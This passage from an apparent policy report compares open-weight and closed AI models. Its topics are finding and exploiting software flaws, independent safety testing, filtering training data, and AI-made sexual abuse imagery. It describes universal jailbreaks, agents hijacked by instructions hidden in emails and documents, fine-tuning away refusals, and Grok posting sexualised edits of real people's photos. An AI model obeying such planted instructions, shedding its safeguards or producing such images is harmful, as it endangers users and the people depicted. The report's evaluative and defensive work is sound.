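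This is a clear case of an open model finding a flaw unaided, but GLM-5.1 is not small. Provos ran it on Z.ai's servers for about $30 per search, roughly what he paid for a mid-priced Claude model. A smaller Qwen model could not follow the procedure at all. His result is more encouraging for security firms that can rent hardware than for maintainers who have only a laptop.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, made a broader comparison on a commercial-grade program whose flaws were not public. They work at Georgian, a Toronto investment firm, and used an open-source harness from the software company Vercel. The harness first used simple rules to pick out about 150 suspicious files. Galea Curmi and Wilde then ran 24 combinations of model and software, which together found 265 confirmed flaws. No combination found much more than 60 per cent of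 these, even in two runs, and 14 per cent of the flaws were found by only one model.

Four of the models were also tested with fuller instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect, instead of a bare request. The severity-weighted yield of flaws rose 86 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and 36 per cent for GLM-5.1, but only 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. A good harness therefore helps people with the weakest models most. Strong low-cost models found about as much as the frontier models, which had a clearer advantage in their low rate of false reports. The true number of flaws in the program is unknown, since the 265 are only those that some model found.

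Few outsiders have been able to compare open models with Mythos directly. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) did so in August for one kind of flaw, in which a web application fails to check whether users are allowed to access the records they request. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs.

| Model | Access | Share of reports that were right | Share of the 144 flaws found |
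|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Hosted | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Mythos | Restricted | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Semgrep concluded that open-weight models were competitive with Mythos. This table supports that, but the comparison is weak. Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it with a different method. GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos is also only about three flaws. Semgrep found that changing the harness around one GPT model changed the share of flaws it found by a factor of 6.5, more than any difference between models. Semgrep sells such a harness, so it kept its own results out of the main ranking.

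Some evidence that people cite for small open models comes from tests of closed ones. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presents AISLE's test alongside *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, by the security company Vidoc Security. But Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were public but not open. Older open models can also be nearly useless. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested several, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and called their accuracy disastrously low. A maintainer who chooses the model that runs fastest on a laptop may get results closer to these than to Fort's.

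### Using a flaw, and the British estimate of the gap

The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI published in July covers attack skills as well as finding flaws. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with four levels of difficulty ranging from a technically trained beginner's to that of an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested them in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and averaged the results of ten runs. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

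AISI then looked for the earlier closed model with about the same results as GLM-5.2 and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they contain no defenders who might notice the intruder. A full network run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with either Claude model.

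AISI warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. A policymaker therefore cannot add four to seven months to estimate when an open model will match today's best closed model in biology. Even for cyber capabilities, the figure describes a past gap. Both Claude models in the comparison came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI did not claim to know whether open models would repeat those advances on the same schedule.

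The best official figures that summer on exploiting software flaws, rather than finding them, came from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark that supplies 41 known flaws and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models got to step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them.

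In July, open models were much closer to the frontier in finding flaws than in exploiting them. That gap favours withholding the strongest models, because doing so would hurt attackers more than defenders. Fort similarly argues that defenders rarely need a complete attack and mostly need to find, check and repair flaws. Provos partly disagrees. He thinks defenders have to trigger a flaw to prove it is real, because otherwise they lose time to false alarms, and that a model poor at exploiting flaws will also be poor at supplying that proof. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, was due about five weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, so the gap didn't stay wide for long.

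## Safety research and independent measurement on open models

The researcher clearbluejar could check Fort's scanner for about $12 because anyone can download GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4. Defenders of open weights expect that this access will also help with the larger job of finding out how models go wrong and how to prevent it. Some of that work requires the weights, but much of it needs only an account with the provider, and some of the most useful work needs more than the weights.

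### How much access a study needs

Researchers can study how a model responds to prompts without having its weights. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests) in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hosted model may even be better for this kind of study, because the provider can fix the problems researchers find for all users at once.

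Other researchers study what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, but a hosted service normally returns only the finished text. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published a study of DeepSeek R1's activations. It trained a second network to find recurring patterns in them, including one that appears when R1 corrects an earlier step in its reasoning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodfire's work as an example of independent safety research that R1's release made possible. Goodfire could not have done the study through an ordinary account, although DeepSeek could have done it without releasing the model.

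Researchers can do some retraining experiments on hosted models, but with less control than on open ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) strip the safeguards from open-weight models and compare them with the originals on dangerous tasks. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the difference grew with model size. Several providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that a few studies have broken safeguards that way. But the provider sees the training examples and can reject them, and it decides how much of the model the customer may change.

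Finally, some questions concern what a model learned from its training data, and a researcher can answer them properly only by controlling that data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained new models from scratch on a public dataset to test what happens when a model's training data excludes dangerous biology. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have been nearly as useless to them as access to an OpenAI model, because both models had already been trained on such material.

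AISI writes that "certain types" of safety research require access to model weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. Counting safety papers by the type of model access they used would show how much of the field this covers.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data

*Deep Ignorance* addresses the main weakness of open weights, which is that users can remove the safeguards. A developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a little further training can bring it out again. Earlier methods of preventing this typically failed within a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples.

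O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out in the first place. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The last 50 billion tokens belonged to a final phase richer in instructions and specialised text. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms from 24,453 documents about potentially hazardous biology. A simple text search then let through every training document with fewer than two of those terms, which was about 92 per cent of them.
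2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and judged which ones were really about the hazardous topics.

The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. At the $4 per chip per hour assumed earlier for GLM-5.2, it would cost about $11,500.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the text search had caught. The weaker version did the same for most of the training and used the classifier only in the final phase, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4 to 5 per cent. So most of the filtering in both versions was crude, and could discard a news report about food poisoning because it contained two of the listed words.

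The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side.

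The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic.

### How well the filter withstood retraining

Filtering withstood tampering with the weights much better than circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. They report that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

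They also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a user with no bad intentions might. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This may be the more useful result for defenders, because a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could remove a conventional safeguard without meaning to, and would have no reason to check.

The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $136 at the same assumed price. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly afford to run thousands, but an attacker may lack good training material. The people who made the biology questions and accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000 on fairly harmless content. If filtering protects anyone, it probably does so by making an attacker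 assemble specialist material, since the computing costs so little.

Even this protection depends on how much the attacker's text needs to contain. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort of collecting such text relates to its effect on the model. They tuned their attacks as well as they could, but a cleverer attacker might do better.

### What filtering cost, and what it missed

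The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers repeated some of the text left after filtering so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

These tests give little evidence that a filtered model would still be useful to a virologist. The researchers measured harmless biology knowledge with questions from school and college courses, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with what they had tried to remove. That was reasonable for their purpose, but legitimate users would be most likely to notice a loss in those fields. The models were also weak to begin with, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions and used the rest of their computing budget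 for the filtering experiments.

The main limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. A filtered model answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented most of this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

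The researchers point out that a person who can find the text with a search tool could read it, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long technical paper that a beginner can't follow and wants explained.

The same limit could be an advantage on a hosted model. A provider could filter dangerous biology out of its model and keep the material in a separate database that only trusted users can consult, as Anthropic gives vetted security firms more help with simulated attacks. An open-weight developer could not restrict access this way, because it cannot control what users look up.

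They also tried to go further by training models on deliberately false biology, but this did not work. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. It has worked well against scientific knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, but poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any part of the data. Filtering can't remove the ability to write a persuasive email, so it doesn't protect against Narayanan and Kapoor's scammer. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it would work for cybersecurity, the subject of most of the July dispute, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is closely tied to the knowledge needed to protect it. For example,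 a model trained without any material on memory errors would not have helped Fort.

### Which developers filter their data

O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they filter training data, but none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, which users can tamper with more than closed ones.

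The most informative case is gpt-oss, the family that includes GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b. Casper and colleagues report that a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers found one form of data filtering ineffective for this family. Filtering may work less well on larger models, this filter may have missed too much, or the study's method of attack may have made the filter irrelevant. Casper and colleagues say that exact comparisons are difficult because model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used.

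Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether filtering protects a given popular model. They can check this for the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose code and training data are largely public, but people would not choose those models for serious work. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It has since written a general one for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, but a framework does not show what data a particular model was trained on.

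If filtering adds less than 1 per cent to the computation, cost is unlikely to be what deters developers from doing it. A company may worry more about losing customers in medicine and drug research, or about discovering only at the end of an expensive training run that the filter removed too much. A developer also gains little from being the only one to filter. Filtering has to be done before training, so it does not change models that people have already downloaded, and an attacker can use an older unfiltered model instead.

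### Measuring GLM-5.2 from outside

Independent measurement, a separate benefit, requires the weights less often than safety research does. In 2026, SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, published an assessment of GLM-5.2 after running the model through a public service, which it could have done even if Z.ai had never released the weights. The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

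Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, which leaves some doubt about how it compares with GLM-5.2 in that field. Safeguards that block criminals also block independent evaluators, so an outsider with an ordinary account may be unable to find out how dangerous a well-protected model would be without its safeguards. SaferAI learned more about GLM-5.2 because it answered the requests, not because it could be downloaded.

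According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's testing centre, CAISI, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI warns that tests run through such services may give different results, especially on safeguards. A provider can add filters that are not part of the model, or change the model between tests. With its own copy, CAISI knew exactly what it was testing, and Z.ai had no opportunity to notice the test and respond to it. The security company Irregular also ran its own copy for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and found the model strongest on short, well-defined hacking tasks.

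CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 decides whether to refuse based on how a request is worded. This would explain why CAISI's results on refusals seem to contradict SaferAI's, and why Hugging Face got help with its attack log. It would also make the model easy to misuse for anyone who doesn't state their purpose. On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more readily than American models did, but less readily than the other Chinese models it tested.

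CAISI also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A company could use this result when choosing a model to read its email.

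Independent measurement can also correct a developer's claims about a model's ability. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI compared models on a well-known public set of programming problems and on PortBench, its own private test, which requires the model to rewrite a program in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
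|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. The two tests measure different skills, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems in training. But a model cannot have memorised PortBench, where CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI did reproduce two of Z.ai's other published scores, in science and mathematics.

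CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, a test that only open weights allow. It does note that such removal is possible, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on the ease of misuse. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues built is meant for this kind of testing, and an assessment of an open-weight model seems incomplete without something like it.

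### What a public institution gains from Apertus

CAISI had to write a private test partly because nobody outside Z.ai knows what data GLM-5.2 was trained on. With a fully open model, researchers can inspect the training data. The best-known public example is Apertus, the Swiss model mentioned at the start. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and copies of the model saved during training.

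According to the developers' technical report, Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and around 40 per cent of the text was not in English. The developers left out pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them, even those collected before the request. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information, and changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat its training text word for word.

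A Swiss data protection office can check these claims by searching the training data for a citizen's home address and then testing whether the model repeats it. A university that wants to use a public benchmark can check whether the questions were in the training data. A ministry that wanted a version without hazardous biology could add a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* to the published scripts and see exactly what it removed. None of this is possible with GLM-5.2. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede this on behalf of open-weight developers, including Z.ai. They list independent scrutiny and replication among the benefits of releasing weights, but acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights alone.

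Apertus is much less capable than the other models in this dispute. Its developers say it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but those models are weaker than the best open-weight ones. In mathematics and programming, it is noticeably weaker than leading open-weight models of a similar size. GLM-5.2 has ten times as many parameters, and Apertus probably could not reconstruct an intrusion from 17,000 log entries. Anyone may repeat its training, but this would take about 27 times as much text as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, a larger network, and a national supercomputer or its equivalent. A small university can still inspect Apertus or retrain it a little, which is more than it can do with the other models.

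The models that are easiest to study properly are among the least dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the most dangerous ones.

### Privileged access, and whether findings carry over

Government institutes already study models stronger than any that can be downloaded. CAISI tested Mythos Preview when the public could not use it, and companies let it test their models' abilities with system-level safeguards switched off. AISI has had similar access. An evaluator with this access can measure a closed model's capabilities, which SaferAI could not do for Claude Opus 4.7. If the aim is to learn what the best models can do to a hospital network, a few institutes with this access will find out sooner and more accurately than any number of university groups with GLM-5.2. The developer can also fix the problems the institutes find before others learn of them.

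Findings on weaker models may also fail to carry over to stronger ones. Measurements of ability do not carry over. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, and that score alone gave no reason to predict that Mythos Preview would score 80.

It is less certain that safeguards tested on small models will work on larger ones. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Language models have also pieced together general knowledge from scattered hints, so a large model might work out some of what a filter had removed. The unexplained failure with gpt-oss is a reason to take this possibility seriously. *Deep Ignorance* calls for repeating the experiment on larger and more capable models.

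When a developer has released a model in many sizes, researchers can at least test whether findings change with scale. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards mattered more in larger models. That trend is a better basis for guessing about the next model than a single result would be, though it is still a guess. Methods probably carry over to other models better than numerical results do. For example, Anthropic could run the *Deep Ignorance* filter on its own training data without relying on results from small models, because it could test the outcome itself.

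The institutes with privileged access don't seem to regard that access as a substitute for open research. *Deep Ignorance* had ten authors, seven of whom worked at AISI. The study required training several versions of a model that differed only in their training data, and it is hard to imagine a company offering to do that with its flagship product.

The developer also decides who gets privileged access, which safeguards to switch off and usually what the evaluator may publish, and it can change these terms later. CAISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2. Z.ai might have preferred a different tester, since CAISI is part of a government that was then considering restrictions on Chinese models. Readers in Beijing may distrust the results for the same reason, but they can download the same weights and repeat at least some of the tests. The two cyber benchmarks are public, but PortBench and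 the safeguard questions are not, so anyone who doubts that GLM-5.2 answers too many biology questions would have to write new questions to check.

When a provider retires or updates a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of the old version. But anyone who keeps a copy of the GLM-5.2 weights that Z.ai released in June 2026 can repeat a study of that model in ten years.

Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview shows the practical value of being able to test a model independently. A researcher with enough chips can run GLM-5.3 and check whether it attacks Chrome's JavaScript engine as well as Anthropic said, but would have to ask Anthropic to check the Mythos Preview results.

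## Sexual abuse imagery made with open image models

Image generators provide four years of evidence, the longest record of what follows a wide release, including how long defences took. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home. Some people used open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of altered sexual images of real people, with no easy defence.

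### How the abuse grew

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, began looking for AI-made ones in early 2023. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), its analysts saw the first examples that spring, seven to nine months after Stable Diffusion came out. People may have made such images earlier without the analysts finding them.

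IWF's totals do not separate images made with open models from those made with hosted ones, so they don't measure how much of the harm open release caused. Faked nude photographs also existed long before 2022. But open weights clearly matter for training models on images of real victims, a practice that IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes as common. The provider of a hosted model could see such training material and refuse it, but nobody checks what a person does with a downloaded copy.

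IWF's counts also grew at very different rates depending on the unit counted. The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from IWF's other totals.

| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 154 per cent in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the number of images and videos combined rose by only 14 per cent, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). If both figures are right, still images fell by about a third that year while videos went from almost none to thousands. Still images then rose again and passed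 the 2025 total by the end of June 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF has also counted webpages with AI-made material. The Japan Times reported 210 in the first half of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, but one page can hold a single image or hundreds.

AI-made images were 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF confirmed in 2025. The share was higher for video, with AI-made videos equal to about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos recorded in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. These figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they leave out images that people make at home and never share.

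American figures are much larger and easier to misread. NCMEC, the national centre that receives reports of child exploitation from technology companies and the public, counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information anyone could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of that year concerned known images of real victims, rather than AI-made ones, that the company had found in its training data. Just over 7,000 of the 2025 reports, or about one in 200, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery, and about 30,000 more concerned attempts.

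The total rose to more than 400,000 even without Amazon, according to a Childlight study described in IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Researchers at Childlight, a research institute, warned that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise. The British and American data support the claim that the abuse grew after 2022, but they don't support any single growth rate.

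### How long each protection took

The table measures each delay from Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022.

| Event | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| IWF analysts see the first AI-made abuse images | Spring 2023 | 7–9 |
| An outside researcher finds abuse images in the LAION-5B training dataset | December 2023 | 16 |
| LAION publishes a cleaned dataset | August 2024 | 24 |
| Runway deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face | August 2024 | 24 |
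| The British government proposes to outlaw models made for child abuse imagery | February 2025 | 30 |
| A British helpline starts asking children whether an image is fake | 2025 | 28–40 |
| The US Take It Down Act becomes law | May 2025 | 33 |
| American platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2026 | 45 |
| The EU ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 51 |

British law treated realistic fakes as photographs before open image models existed, so IWF could act on the first AI-made images without waiting for Parliament. It adds them to its list of hashes, short codes calculated from images, which websites use to recognise copies when someone tries to upload them. A hash only helps once an analyst has seen the image, so hashing is better at limiting the spread of known images than at stopping new ones, which a generator can produce continually.

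Removing a model from a hosting site was slower and achieved less. Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face almost two years later, but other people's copies remained available.

The Take It Down Act limits the circulation of existing images by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and by requiring platforms to remove them when a victim asks. The British offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce child abuse imagery, so police can act before anyone shares an image. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the Free Press Journal. Police still have to find the offender, and no one else receives a record when a person uses a downloaded model.

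The EU's ban, added to the AI Act, covers both nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and systems that make child abuse imagery (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It applies from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Companies may not sell systems built for these purposes, and they may not put more general systems on the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

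That description fits a commercial app better than a set of weights. Regulators have not yet established whether refusals that users can remove count as reasonable safety measures. The AI Act also largely exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who runs a downloaded model at home is mainly subject to national criminal law. IWF notes that not every member state has outlawed AI-made child abuse imagery. A directive that would require them to do so was still a proposal when IWF published its 2025 figures.

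### What openness contributed

Openness contributed most directly to the audit of LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The German nonprofit LAION had published the dataset, so David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, could examine part of it without asking LAION or Stability AI. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the results.

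His team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.6 per cent of the dataset (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). They compared the images' hashes with those of known abuse images (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023). They found more than 3,000 suspected images and confirmed 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher, because hashes can't identify an image that no authority has recorded, and the team didn't examine most of the dataset.

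LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their datasets might contain such images, according to public chats that 404 Media found. They withdrew the dataset only in response to an outside audit. A version with thousands of links removed was back online the following year, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). This is good evidence that outsiders can correct a problem that the people responsible have left alone.

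But Thiel's audit depended on open data, and he could not have done it if Stability AI had released the same model and kept its training data secret. Most of the open-weight models in the July 2026 dispute were released without their training data, so their defenders can't claim this benefit for them. The open dataset also gave everyone who downloaded it the links to the abuse images. LAION later removed the links, but this did not change the weights of models already trained on the dataset. Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Thiel, names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of those models. O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering out hazardous biology gives some hope for future models, but they did not test image generators.

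Closed developers can also audit their own data, and at least one did so earlier. Google built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset, found pornographic and racist material in an audit, and decided in 2022 not to release the model, according to Fortune (2023). In the same article, OpenAI said that it did not use LAION and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors. Thiel could not check that claim with the method he used on LAION-5B. He also didn't examine other public datasets, according to another Fortune article (2023), so their openness allowed an audit but didn't ensure that anyone did one.

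Outsiders may learn little from a private audit, as Amazon's reports show. A spokesperson said that nearly all the reports came from scanning non-proprietary training data, and that the company's deliberately cautious scanning produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon could protect its own models by keeping suspected images out of them. But investigators got more than a million reports that they could not act on, and other developers did not learn which sources to avoid. After Thiel's audit, by contrast, anyone who had used LAION-5B knew to clean or delete their data.

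Detectors trained on the output of open models are a weaker example. A researcher can use an open model to produce any number of harmless pictures, then train a second model to distinguish them from photographs. A hosted generator can also supply pictures, but its owner may limit their number or forbid this use. But these detectors tend to do worse on images from unfamiliar generators, and people keep modifying open models.

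By its own account, the IWF relies on its analysts' experience to recognise AI-made images. Analysts once looked for an overly polished style, but by 2025 many images were grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs. Often they can tell that an image is artificial only because they know the victim and her real photographs. A reliable detector would help police decide whether a child needs rescuing now, and would help courts when a defendant claims that genuine evidence is AI-made. It would help less with removing images in Britain, where a realistic image is illegal whether it is real or AI-made. There is little public evidence that detectors trained on open models have reduced this abuse.

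Open weights also helped independent testers less here than in cybersecurity, because being able to download a model does not exempt them from the law against making such images. Researchers may test on their own computers whether a model can attack software, but if they test whether it can produce child abuse imagery and it does, they may have committed a crime. The British government has announced plans to let designated authorities test models for this ability.

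### Grok, a hosted comparison

Providers do not always prevent abuse of the models they control. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, often to put women in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, of which The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

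The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had once sued, produced a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images of men, women or children over eleven days. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and applied the result to 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's definition included people in swimwear or underwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The group also did not examine the original photographs or establish whether people had consented. Its figure is therefore not an estimate of illegal images and cannot be compared with IWF's counts of confirmed crimes.

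X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January, ten or eleven days after the period CCDH studied began, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. According to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), X announced the following week that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes and that it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. The British regulator Ofcom continued its investigation. CCDH's estimate ends on 8 January, so it can't show how well the restrictions worked.

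Even so, the provider of a hosted model could change the service for every user within about two weeks. Nobody has been able to change Stable Diffusion for all its users in four years. Governments could also put pressure on the company behind the hosted model. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and several other governments opened investigations.

However, the speed of the response depended on public pressure, even though X had the technical means to prevent the abuse. Its first restriction left the feature available to paying customers. Hosting also made the harm worse in one respect, since users could alter a woman's photograph and show the result to her followers in the same place, whereas a person with an open model has to find an audience. Stopping production did not remove images that were already public, and CCDH reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of minors it had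 found remained available.

Reporters could count the images made by Grok, a hosted model, because it posted them on a public network, but they can't count the images people make at home with an open model. This is partly why the Grok scandal looks larger than anything linked to Stable Diffusion.

Some services fall between the two. IWF found subscription sites that sold users the means to generate images of particular children, including known abuse victims. The operator of such a site may run an open model on its own servers. The operator could monitor customers as easily as X can, but does not want to stop them. Police can close the site, and the EU ban gives regulators another reason to act against it, but the operator can start again elsewhere with the same weights.

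### Who bore the harm

While governments and companies built these protections, the harm fell mostly on girls and women. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI-made child abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025, and the largest age group was seven to ten. Some of the children had been photographed while being abused, and years later new models let strangers make more images of them.

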